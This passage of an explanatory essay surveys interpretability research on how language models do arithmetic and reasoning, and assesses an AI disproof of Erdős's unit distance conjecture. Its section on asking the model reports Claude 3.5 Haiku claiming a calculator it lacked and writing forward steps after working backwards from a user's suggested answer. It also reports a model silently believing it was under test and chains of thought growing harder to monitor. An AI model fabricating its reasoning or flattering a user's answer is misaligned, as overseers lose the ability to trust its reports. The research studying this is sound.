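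No step in this process carries the 1, although Haiku described carrying it when asked how it got the answer. The estimate makes carrying unnecessary. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so for any estimate between 90 and 100, the closest one is 95. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is wrong by ten.

Language models make errors of roughly this kind. *Close enough?* cites an analysis of long sums, such as sums of ten-digit numbers, in which mistakes tended to be off by one in a digit. The explanation was that noise pushes an internal estimate of the carry over the boundary between two digits.

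The feature for 6 + 9 is in effect one entry in an addition table for single digits. Lindsey and colleagues searched for other texts that activate it and found some that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began at minute 6, so Haiku predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a list of references that included an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and Haiku predicted 1995.

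The researchers then tested whether the table entry contributed to this date. They suppressed the feature for 6 + 9 and activated the one for 9 + 9 instead. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the year should have changed from 1995 to 1998, and it did. This is good evidence because the explanation predicted the specific wrong answer, not just that there would be an error.

Haiku can also use the result of a sum without giving it as the answer. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But other features indicate that the expression continues, and the model then uses the 9 as an input to the multiplication, which gives 27.

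The same table entry therefore works in several kinds of text and as one step in a longer calculation. This is much more flexible than storing the answer to 36 + 59. But Lindsey and colleagues don't know how Haiku recognizes that a list of references requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. A person would probably find those steps harder than adding 36 and 59.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

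If arithmetic relies partly on a memorized table, damaging a model's memory should damage its arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried something close to this on an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

They looked for memorized text in directions in which the weights can change without much effect on the average loss. In the picture of a ball in a valley, the valley floor is nearly flat in these directions. Changing the weights that store a text has a large effect on the model's predictions for that text, but different texts rely on different directions, so the effect on the average is small. Suppose that one text out of a thousand has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none. The average curvature is then 0.1. A direction that a general skill relies on, with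 a curvature of 1 for every text, has an average of 1, ten times as much.

Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest directions from some of the weights in three of the model's layers. They compared the model's scores on various tasks before and after the removal.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
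| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

After the edit, the model's recitation mostly disappeared, while its logical reasoning was largely unaffected. Its arithmetic declined more than its recall of facts. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as before and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

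Merullo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the loss in arithmetic. A model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or exact calculation may require directions in the weights that matter for few texts, even if those directions are part of a sophisticated mechanism such as the helix. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations, because it identifies directions that rarely matter, and such directions don't necessarily store memorized text.

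The table entry for 6 + 9 shows why. It is useful in sums, star tables and references, but only when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and most texts contain no addition. Averaged over many texts, its direction would probably look flat. We would therefore expect a large drop in arithmetic performance if the model uses a reusable table, so the drop doesn't show that the model had stored the answers to whole problems. We also can't learn much from the numbers in the sheep problem, because 20 + 80 + 160 could be a familiar sum or a new one.

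The good results in logic also need some caution, because the scores measure correct answers, not valid reasoning. Merullo and colleagues give the example of "False or not (True) and False", which is false. The original model wrongly evaluated part of the expression as true and answered "True". The edited model made the same mistake but also replaced an "or" with an "and", and the two errors canceled out to give the right answer.

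### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of these studies looked at models whose arithmetic came from pretraining. Models that solve research problems have also had a lot of reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) examines what this training changes inside a model. Nagar and Tan trained three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can calculate the best moves in each one.

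After training, the models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and the setup, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format. Nagar and Tan then measured how clearly the models' internal activity separated different kinds of positions. In the best model, the separation score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. The score for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194, and the score for symmetry, meaning which positions are rotations or reflections of each other, fell from 26 to 12.

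The models already contained the basic information before this training, since simple classifiers could perfectly read the stage of the game and whose turn it was from their activity. Nagar and Tan concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the models to make more use of the information in the prompt, and hadn't given them new strategic concepts.

Their results on symmetry support part of this. If we rotate the board, the best move rotates with it. But the models chose corresponding moves on such boards only 56.7% of the time for positions in their training data and 57.7% of the time for new ones. They also learned about equally well when the training data contained no rotation or reflection of any test position. The models evidently made little use of symmetry, but they can't have relied mainly on memorized boards either. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar middle ground in arithmetic.

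The broader conclusion has weaker support, partly because of the results of Nagar and Tan's own interventions. They copied the activity from one board into the model's run on another with a different best move. At layer 25 of 28, this changed the move to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. At layers 13, 17 and 21, it had no effect. The changes from reinforcement learning were strongest around layer 12, so it isn't clear that they caused the better play.

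Nagar and Tan also measured the activity only at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning, so they would have missed it if a model worked out in its written steps that it could create two threats at once. They don't claim that their results apply to the largest models.

### Is a lookup table a trick or an algorithm?

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that gives the right answer to every problem of a certain kind. The schoolbook method of addition is an algorithm, but it also needs a lookup table. A child who adds 36 and 59 has to know that 6 + 9 is 15, and needs a rule for carrying and moving to the next column. With this rule, a table of 100 single-digit sums is enough to add numbers of any length.

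Haiku's table entry for 6 + 9 is therefore a stored answer to a one-digit problem, which Haiku reuses for sums it may never have seen. Haiku is both remembering and calculating, a bit like the child, who remembers the small sum and calculates the larger one.

Whether Haiku's whole method is an algorithm depends on its estimates. If they are always within 5 of the right answer for two-digit numbers, the method is an unusual but sound algorithm for such sums. If they come from many separate rules that are accurate only for some numbers, "bag of heuristics" is the better name. Lindsey and colleagues traced too few sums to tell. Either way, the method doesn't extend to longer numbers as the schoolbook method does, because an estimate of a ten-digit sum would also have to be within 5. A model needs another method for sums like that, such as writing out the columns.

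A method can also combine many weak clues and still be an algorithm. The tiny network does this when it adds modulo 113, since on some of its circles a wrong answer scores almost as well as the right one. But a single formula produces all of its clues and gives the right answer the highest combined score in all 12,769 sums. Nobody has found a formula like this behind the rules in Llama 3. Tao defined cleverness as solving problems by "somewhat ad hoc" means, which can be made fairly exact in arithmetic by calling a method more ad hoc if it needs more separate rules to cover the same problems. By this standard, the tiny network's method is hardly ad hoc, while Llama 3's seems to be, at least until someone finds a simpler description of it.

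## What interpretability can establish

Llama 3's rules of thumb for arithmetic may follow from a simple formula that researchers have missed, or the model may have only the rules. People use "uninterpretable" for both cases, and also for a finished proof that nobody can follow.

### Three meanings of "uninterpretable"

A computation may seem uninterpretable only because nobody has explained it yet. The most famous example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network packs unrelated things together when it runs out of neurons. Cammarata helped to propose this idea, but his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues against it and attributes the apparent mixing to poor tools and flaws in the network's design. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger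 thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of looking at the pictures again for one thing they might all show and finding a V shape.

Cammarata found a similar case in a large language model. One neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses that looked like random characters. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them too. Neither network had changed, so the label "uninterpretable" had described the state of the research.

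Other computations may have no short explanation. The tiny network that adds modulo 113 gives 12,769 answers, and five frequencies and a formula account for all of them. If someone had instead filled in the table of answers by rolling a 113-sided die for each entry, the result could have been any of 113¹²⁷⁶⁹ tables, a number with 26,216 digits. There are only about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible explanations of up to 1,000 characters using 100 different symbols. Nearly all of the tables therefore have no explanation that short, and neither does a network that reproduces one of those tables.

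Some of what language models learn resembles a random table. No rule links France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, so the part of a model that stores capital cities has to be about as complicated as a list of them, which is long even though each entry is easy to understand. Chris Olah of Anthropic has been more pessimistic, suggesting that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

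It is very hard to show that a computation has no short explanation, because a failed search may have missed one that exists. No general method can find the shortest description of a table. The networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a disordered mix of frequencies until someone studied them with a more suitable tool.

Finally, people may be unable to follow the output. According to the Spanish news site Okdiario, Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that mathematics was very close to a situation in which someone proves and verifies a major result but no human can understand or explain it. A proof assistant doesn't help, because it checks that each step follows without explaining why the result is true. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more hopeful. He expects people to find new questions in a huge collection of machine proofs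 and to look for ways to understand them. If he is right, some of these proofs will eventually become readable.

People can understand a computation and still be unable to read its output. For example, any programmer can understand a short program that checks a billion cases one after another, but the proof it prints can be too long for anyone to read. Tao's warning in Philadelphia was about the output, while in December 2025 he applied "uninterpretable" to the computation, the means by which AI tools solve problems. Research on a model's internal activity is directly relevant to the December remark, but it may not make a proof easier to follow.

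### What a probe shows

The simplest way to study a model's internal activity is with a probe, a small classifier used to detect a piece of information in that activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons. Researchers feed it many texts about cats and find that the neurons' average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction, and we can score a new text by how far its activity points that way. A text that produces 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.825. A text that produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores only 0.08, so it probably isn't about cats.

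A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it. Much of the information in a prompt stays in the activity whether or not it matters to the answer, and a probe can find it there. In Nagar and Tan's study of tic-tac-toe, probes could read the stage of the game perfectly even before the models had learned to play well.

A probe may also detect something other than the property it is named for. If all the texts about cats are short and all the others are long, a "cat" probe could be detecting length.

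### What an intervention shows

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku could reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

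"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It identifies features for Dallas, Texas and state capitals. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that push it towards naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something else. When the Texas features were suppressed and California features taken from a sentence about Oakland were activated, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

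The swap is the best of these results because, as in the test with the *Polymer* article, it produced the new answer that the explanation predicts. Haiku also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Lindsey and colleagues therefore concluded that the model reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

Interventions can also show at what point a model uses information. Researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made Haiku write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". When the researchers suppressed both words and activated "green" instead, the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. So Haiku had selected a possible ending in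 advance, although it generates one token at a time.

Researchers can read too much into an intervention in two ways. If nothing changes, the model may still use the part in question, because another part can take over. Llama 3 often got sums right without one type of rule because other rules supported the same answer. If something does change, that may be because the researchers pushed the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a strong push. Their way of intervening also guarantees some effects on other features, so they rightly give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed.

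### What a full account would predict

A full account of a mechanism should let someone predict what the model will do with new inputs, including where it will go wrong. The explanation of the modulo-113 network comes close, because anyone can use the network's five frequencies to calculate the score of every answer to every sum without running the network.

The explanation of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 falls short of this. It correctly predicted the effect of swapping one table entry. But it can't predict Haiku's mistakes in ordinary sums, because we don't know when Haiku's estimate of the total is too far off.

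A probe or an intervention on one problem can show how a model solved that problem. To predict how the model would solve another, researchers also need to know when it uses the same mechanism, which is hard to establish.

### How much the maps leave out

Lindsey and colleagues map Haiku's features in what they call attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, introduces the method. The researchers train a second, more readable model to imitate part of the original, and draw the map mostly from this replacement. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million features. Where its activity differs from Haiku's, the map includes a correction that nobody can interpret.

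"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" roughly estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there the findings capture only a small part of what the model does. The paper reports planned rhymes in about half of the poems examined, but it is unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised the others or the replacement model lacked the right features to show planning.

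The figure of a quarter also overstates how well these graphs explain long solutions, because each graph explains the choice of only one token. A proof with 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs and a way to tell which of them matter.

The maps copy the original model's attention, which moves information between tokens, but don't explain it. In one case, the same intervention had opposite effects depending on whether attention was held fixed. A trick question had got Haiku to begin a dangerous answer, but after one sentence it broke off with "However" and refused to continue. The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence had helped to trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off and held attention fixed, Haiku mostly refused straight away, without the "However". When they switched the features off and let attention change as well, it went on answering.

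Features can also be less specific than their names suggest. Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no obvious connection to God.

Cammarata is much more optimistic and thinks researchers can study neurons directly, without building a replacement. In early checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with a few related side jobs. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

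His essay impressed many people at AI companies, but thezvi found that interpretability researchers were more restrained. Some readers took it to mean that the share of interpretable neurons had jumped from 1.7% to 90%, but thezvi points out that these figures aren't comparable. It is also hard to know how strict the standard behind the 90% is. According to Cammarata, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This explanation makes sense, but a label that can be extended this way can fit many responses after the fact. A better test would be to give people only the label and ask them to predict which new texts activate the neuron.

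Even perfect labels for a model's neurons wouldn't explain how it solves a problem. A large model has millions of neurons, and knowing what each one does helps, but one still has to find out how they pass information to one another. Cammarata thinks this will get easier as more neurons are explained, because each explanation limits what the neighboring neurons could be doing.

### When several explanations fit

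Suppose a tiny network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It copies each number to its own internal unit, then adds all three at once. Maria thinks it first adds *a* and *b*, then adds *c*, while Jonas thinks it first adds *b* and *c*, then adds *a*.

They test their explanations on the input 2, 3, 4, for which the network gives 9. Maria copies the activity of the first two units from a run on 10, 20, 30. Her explanation predicts 30 + 4 = 34, and the network gives 34. Jonas copies the last two units instead. His explanation predicts 2 + 50 = 52, and the network gives 52. Every swap of this kind will support both explanations, although the network never calculates either partial sum.

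Researchers call an explanation identifiable if the evidence can distinguish it from the alternatives. Maria's and Jonas's explanations aren't identifiable with these tests. Both used causal abstraction, in which an explanation is a simple algorithm whose steps correspond to parts of the network. The explanation passes if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Both explanations passed only because Maria and Jonas were allowed to say that a partial sum was spread over two units, and would have failed if they had to find it in a single unit. A successful match is weaker evidence for an explanation when researchers have more freedom in matching steps to parts.

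The same problem occurs in real models. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the features of the same model reported different results. Researchers have also found support for two theories of how GPT-J does arithmetic, one based on rotations and the other on many separate rules, though the two may be compatible.

Interventions are often better at eliminating explanations than at choosing between those that remain. Maria's swap rules out the possibility that the network had memorized the answer 9, and the California swap rules out the possibility that Haiku used only the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Eliminating explanations may be enough to settle whether a model looked up its answer.

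### Does a single direction separate reasoning from recall?

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the bold claim that a model has something like an internal dial that moves it between reasoning and remembering.

They studied four small models with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o sorted the questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, into those that mostly need reasoning and those that mostly need memory. The researchers added math problems to the reasoning group and factual questions to the memory group. For each question, they recorded the model's activity at the last token before its answer. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

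*r* = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

The result, *r*, is a direction, like the one for cats. It separated the two groups well in all four models, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Questions that GPT-4o had rated as needing more reasoning tended to lie further along it, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle.

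So far this is a probe. Hong and colleagues then intervened by adding a multiple of *r* to the activity *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

For example, α = 0.1 moves the activity by a tenth of the distance between the two averages. They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and chose its size using a separate set of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the activity was moved.

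| Model | Memory questions from MMLU-Pro | Reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro | Grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

In one of their examples, Llama 3 was asked how fast a sound wave with frequency 4*f* travels, given that a wave with frequency *f* travels at speed *v*. It started calculating and answered *v*/4. After a push towards memory, it wrote that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency and correctly answered *v*.

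Hong and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, the set of grade-school problems with altered names and numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt their performance more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a slight push improved their scores on the originals. They suspect that the models had seen the originals in training and partly remembered the answers. The result connects a direction inside the model to the kind of test researchers use to detect memorization from a model's answers.

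The direction clearly affects performance, but there are reasons to doubt that it controls how much the models reason. The gains were large on multiple-choice questions but mostly small on GSM8K, the plainest test of reasoning in the table. The models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so part of the gain may have come from helping them respond in the way each type of test required. The researchers also chose which way to steer the models for each group of questions. The results therefore show that steering along this direction can improve performance, but not that the models themselves use it to switch between reasoning and memory.

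Another of their results is weaker than it sounds. They collected 184 questions that Llama 3 got wrong and whose position along *r* didn't match GPT-4o's rating. When they pushed the model to the side that matched the rating, it got 21% of them right. But the model's starting score was zero only because they had selected its mistakes. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so if a push merely made the model guess again, it would get around 10% right.

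### The same direction after more training

In August 2026, Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* tested whether such a direction survives further training. This matters because DiRL, a training method, calculates the direction once, at the start, and uses it to guide reinforcement learning throughout.

Nabi used a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. Math problems are usually longer than factual questions, and in an early version of the experiment, a classifier given only the length of each question sorted 96.5% correctly. Nabi therefore put together 200 math problems and 200 factual questions of similar lengths, which reduced this figure to 65%.

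A single direction in the model's activity sorted 99.75% of these questions correctly, or 399 of 400. A classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the activity did no better. But a classifier based only on which words the questions contained got 96%, so using the model's activity improved the result by only 15 questions. The direction might mostly reflect the different words used in math problems and trivia.

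Nabi then looked at a public version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on grade-school math. A new direction, calculated from this model's activity, still sorted 99.5% of the questions, but it differed from the old one. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.453 over the model's 28 layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63°. In the layer with the biggest change, the angle was 80°.

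Some of the old direction remained. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, typically with a cosine of about 0.03 in size, so 0.453 is far above what chance would produce. Nabi tested each direction only on its own model, so we don't know how well the old direction would have sorted the questions in the new one.

The rotation also doesn't show that the model had begun to reason differently. Even within the original model, Nabi calculated the direction in two ways, once from the averages and once by training a classifier. Around layer 15, both directions sorted the questions almost perfectly, yet they were about 43° apart (a cosine of 0.73). Evidently many directions can sort the questions, and the method partly determines which one it finds. Nabi acknowledges that a model can carry out the same computation after its activity has rotated,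 and that a direction that doesn't change may have no effect on anything.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Nabi confirmed that one direction can separate the two kinds of questions, but made no interventions that could test whether the direction controls anything. The experiment also involved only one very small model and one further round of training, which someone else had carried out. Even so, the result counts against treating the direction as a permanent part of the model.

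A more basic problem is that "memorization" can mean either recalling a fact or depending on particular training examples. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is recalling a fact, but its answer may not depend on any particular document. Nabi uses the term "factual recall" for this reason, and points out that a model can sometimes infer a fact, or solve a math problem with a memorized template. Hong and colleagues define memorization as failing when a question changes, and leave open whether their direction is related to dependence on particular training examples. We therefore can't determine from a model's position on the direction whether it copied a solution.

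### Asking the model

Asking a model how it solved a problem is much easier than tracing its computation, but the model's explanation may be wrong, like Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Haiku gave that explanation after answering, so it can't have helped to produce the answer.

A chain of thought is different because the model writes it first and then uses it as input. Lindsey and colleagues examined three. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph indicated that it had worked this out from the 64, so this chain of thought was faithful.

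The other two problems involved the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one case it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without caring whether it is true. They add that Haiku may have done some calculation that their method can't detect.

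In the other case, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to exactly 4, but the true value is about 0.755 (in radians), which leads to about 3.78. The graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer.

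The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, which moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku consistently produced steps that led to whatever the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, it always got 8 for the root of 64, though with some second-guessing. Anyone can change the suggested answer without looking inside the model, and this test is perhaps the most convincing part of the study because the explanation of the mechanism correctly predicted the results on new inputs.

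The graphs didn't show why Haiku attended to the user's suggestion, because they don't explain attention patterns. The prompts were also somewhat artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find.

Three examples can't show how often chains of thought are unfaithful, and the rate depends a lot on how a model was trained. In Nadgir and colleagues' equation experiments, right answers followed wrong reasoning far more often in the model that listed only operations than in the one that wrote out each equation. But the researchers deliberately disturbed the steps, so their rates don't show how often a leading model's reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use.

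A chain of thought can also mislead by leaving something out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that can detect some of these omissions. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to contain information useful for reconstructing the activity.

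When the team applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though it hadn't written so. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, reports that signs of this belief appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that the model never mentioned it in 7 of those 10. The tool also reported the belief about 4% of the time in ordinary conversations used for comparison, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or directly changed the model's awareness of being tested, which is more persuasive.

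Like a chain of thought, the tool's descriptions may not be accurate. Training rewards them only for allowing a good reconstruction of the model's activity, not for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. A fluent description is a useful lead, but it still needs support from an intervention or a successful prediction.

### Giving up on a complete explanation

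Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much of the work on feature maps, changed its priorities in 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now focuses more on work that can help with AI safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

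A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues (December 2025), describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the work happens internally, everything in a chain of thought can be accurate and the most important step can still be missing.

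The new priorities make sense for safety, because researchers can detect that a model is hiding something without knowing how it does algebra. But the priorities also make these teams less likely to explain soon, step by step, how a model found a famous proof. Cammarata's approach might produce such an explanation sooner, if neurons are as easy to understand as he believes.

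## New mathematics as a test of novelty

Nobody can yet explain step by step how a model found a famous proof, but experts can compare the proof with what mathematicians had already published. Open problems suit this comparison because a model can't have copied an answer that nobody had. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the International Mathematical Olympiad problems already had known answers when several models solved five of the six in July 2025.

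An answer can be new even when the method isn't, and we can call this a new result. For example, the sum of two random ten-digit numbers is almost certainly new, but a child can find it with the schoolbook method. A new combination puts known methods together in a way nobody had tried, such as using a theorem about prime numbers to answer a question in geometry. A new method is a technique that wasn't in the literature and that people can use elsewhere. The boundaries are blurry, because a combination that keeps working on other problems becomes a method itself.

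### Open problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to the news site My AI News, the solutions were already in the literature.

A problem may be listed as open simply because the people who keep the list don't know of a solution. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that settled Erdős problem 1089, although the paper's author hadn't realized it. Some of these forgotten proofs never mention Erdős, so a person searching for his name would miss them. Finding them is valuable. One mathematician interviewed for the article, who had once or twice got unstuck on a proof thanks to a result a model pointed out, objected to calling a model "just a search engine". But because such forgotten proofs exist, somebody has to search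 the literature before calling an AI's solution new.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced that a model had disproved one of Erdős's favorite conjectures. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and traced its ideas to earlier work. Their paper is the best available evidence on how original an AI's solution to a well-known problem was.

### The unit distance problem

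If we place *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946, Erdős found that a grid gives many more pairs if we count a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance is 1. For example, a knight's move in chess has length √5. In the middle of a large board, a knight has 8 moves, and each pair of squares is counted twice, once from each square, so there are about 4*n* pairs at distance √5. There are 16 moves of length √65, such as 1 across and 8 up or 4 across and 7 up, and 32 moves of length √1105.

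These lengths work well because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17. We can write the grid point (*a*, *b*) as *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind, with whole numbers *a* and *b*, are called Gaussian integers, and some ordinary primes split into two factors among them:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*)

To get a move of length √65, we choose one factor from each pair and multiply them. Choosing 2 + *i* and 3 + 2*i* gives 4 + 7*i*, and choosing 2 + *i* and 3 − 2*i* gives 8 − *i*. Each additional prime of this type doubles the number of choices but makes the moves longer, so we need a bigger grid.

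Erdős's grids have about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks very slowly towards 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, every large enough set of *n* points has fewer than *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. The best proven upper limit is much higher, at around *n*^(4/3). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing ever larger sets with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for one fixed δ above 0.

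Tao explained why this works in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a July post on his blog What's new. The Gaussian integers have degree 2, because two whole numbers describe each of them. Other number systems have a higher degree *D*, and in the best case an ordinary prime splits into *D* factors there, which form *D*/2 pairs. With *t* primes, we can choose one factor from each of *Dt*/2 pairs, which gives 2^(*Dt*/2) moves of the same length. If the primes are all roughly of size *T*, we need about *T*^(*Dt*/2) points. So if *n* is the number of points, the number of moves from each point is about

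2^(*Dt*/2) = *n*^(log 2 / log *T*)

The exponent depends only on the size of the primes. In the Gaussian integers, *D* is always 2, so the only way to get more moves is to use more primes. The small primes soon run out, so *T* grows and the exponent falls towards 0. The AI's construction keeps the same primes and increases *D* instead, so *T* doesn't grow and the exponent doesn't fall.

The best case never quite occurs. In most number systems of high degree, numbers can factor in more than one way, so many of the choices don't correspond to any number. The numbers can also be spread so thinly that too few fall in the region we need. Both problems usually get worse quickly as the degree rises.

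The proof deals with them using known tools. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 work provides infinite towers of number systems in which both losses stay small enough. Some choices don't correspond to numbers, so the proof sorts all the choices into classes. There are far more choices than classes, so some class contains many choices, and dividing one choice by another from the same class gives a number. Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar argument in 2007 for a different purpose. Finally, the proof turns the resulting high-dimensional grid into a set of points in the plane.

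### How original was it?

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, attributes the crucial ideas to earlier work, "at least in retrospect". Coding theorists had used the same kind of towers since Lenstra, and others had used them to pack spheres. The new step, according to Alon and colleagues, is letting the degree go to infinity in this problem.

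One of the nine, Will Sawin, explains why people could easily have missed this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick another number system and take more and more primes in it. But this gives the same bound in every system, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters, let alone that one should try an endless sequence of them. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked briefly and unsuccessfully for a counterexample using many number systems of limited degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

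Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the Erdős problems, thinks a person would have needed four things to find the counterexample: a lot of time to spend on the problem, a serious intent to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, an expectation that other number systems would help, and enough knowledge of towers of such systems. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they did reading the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to ask them before the AI's proof.

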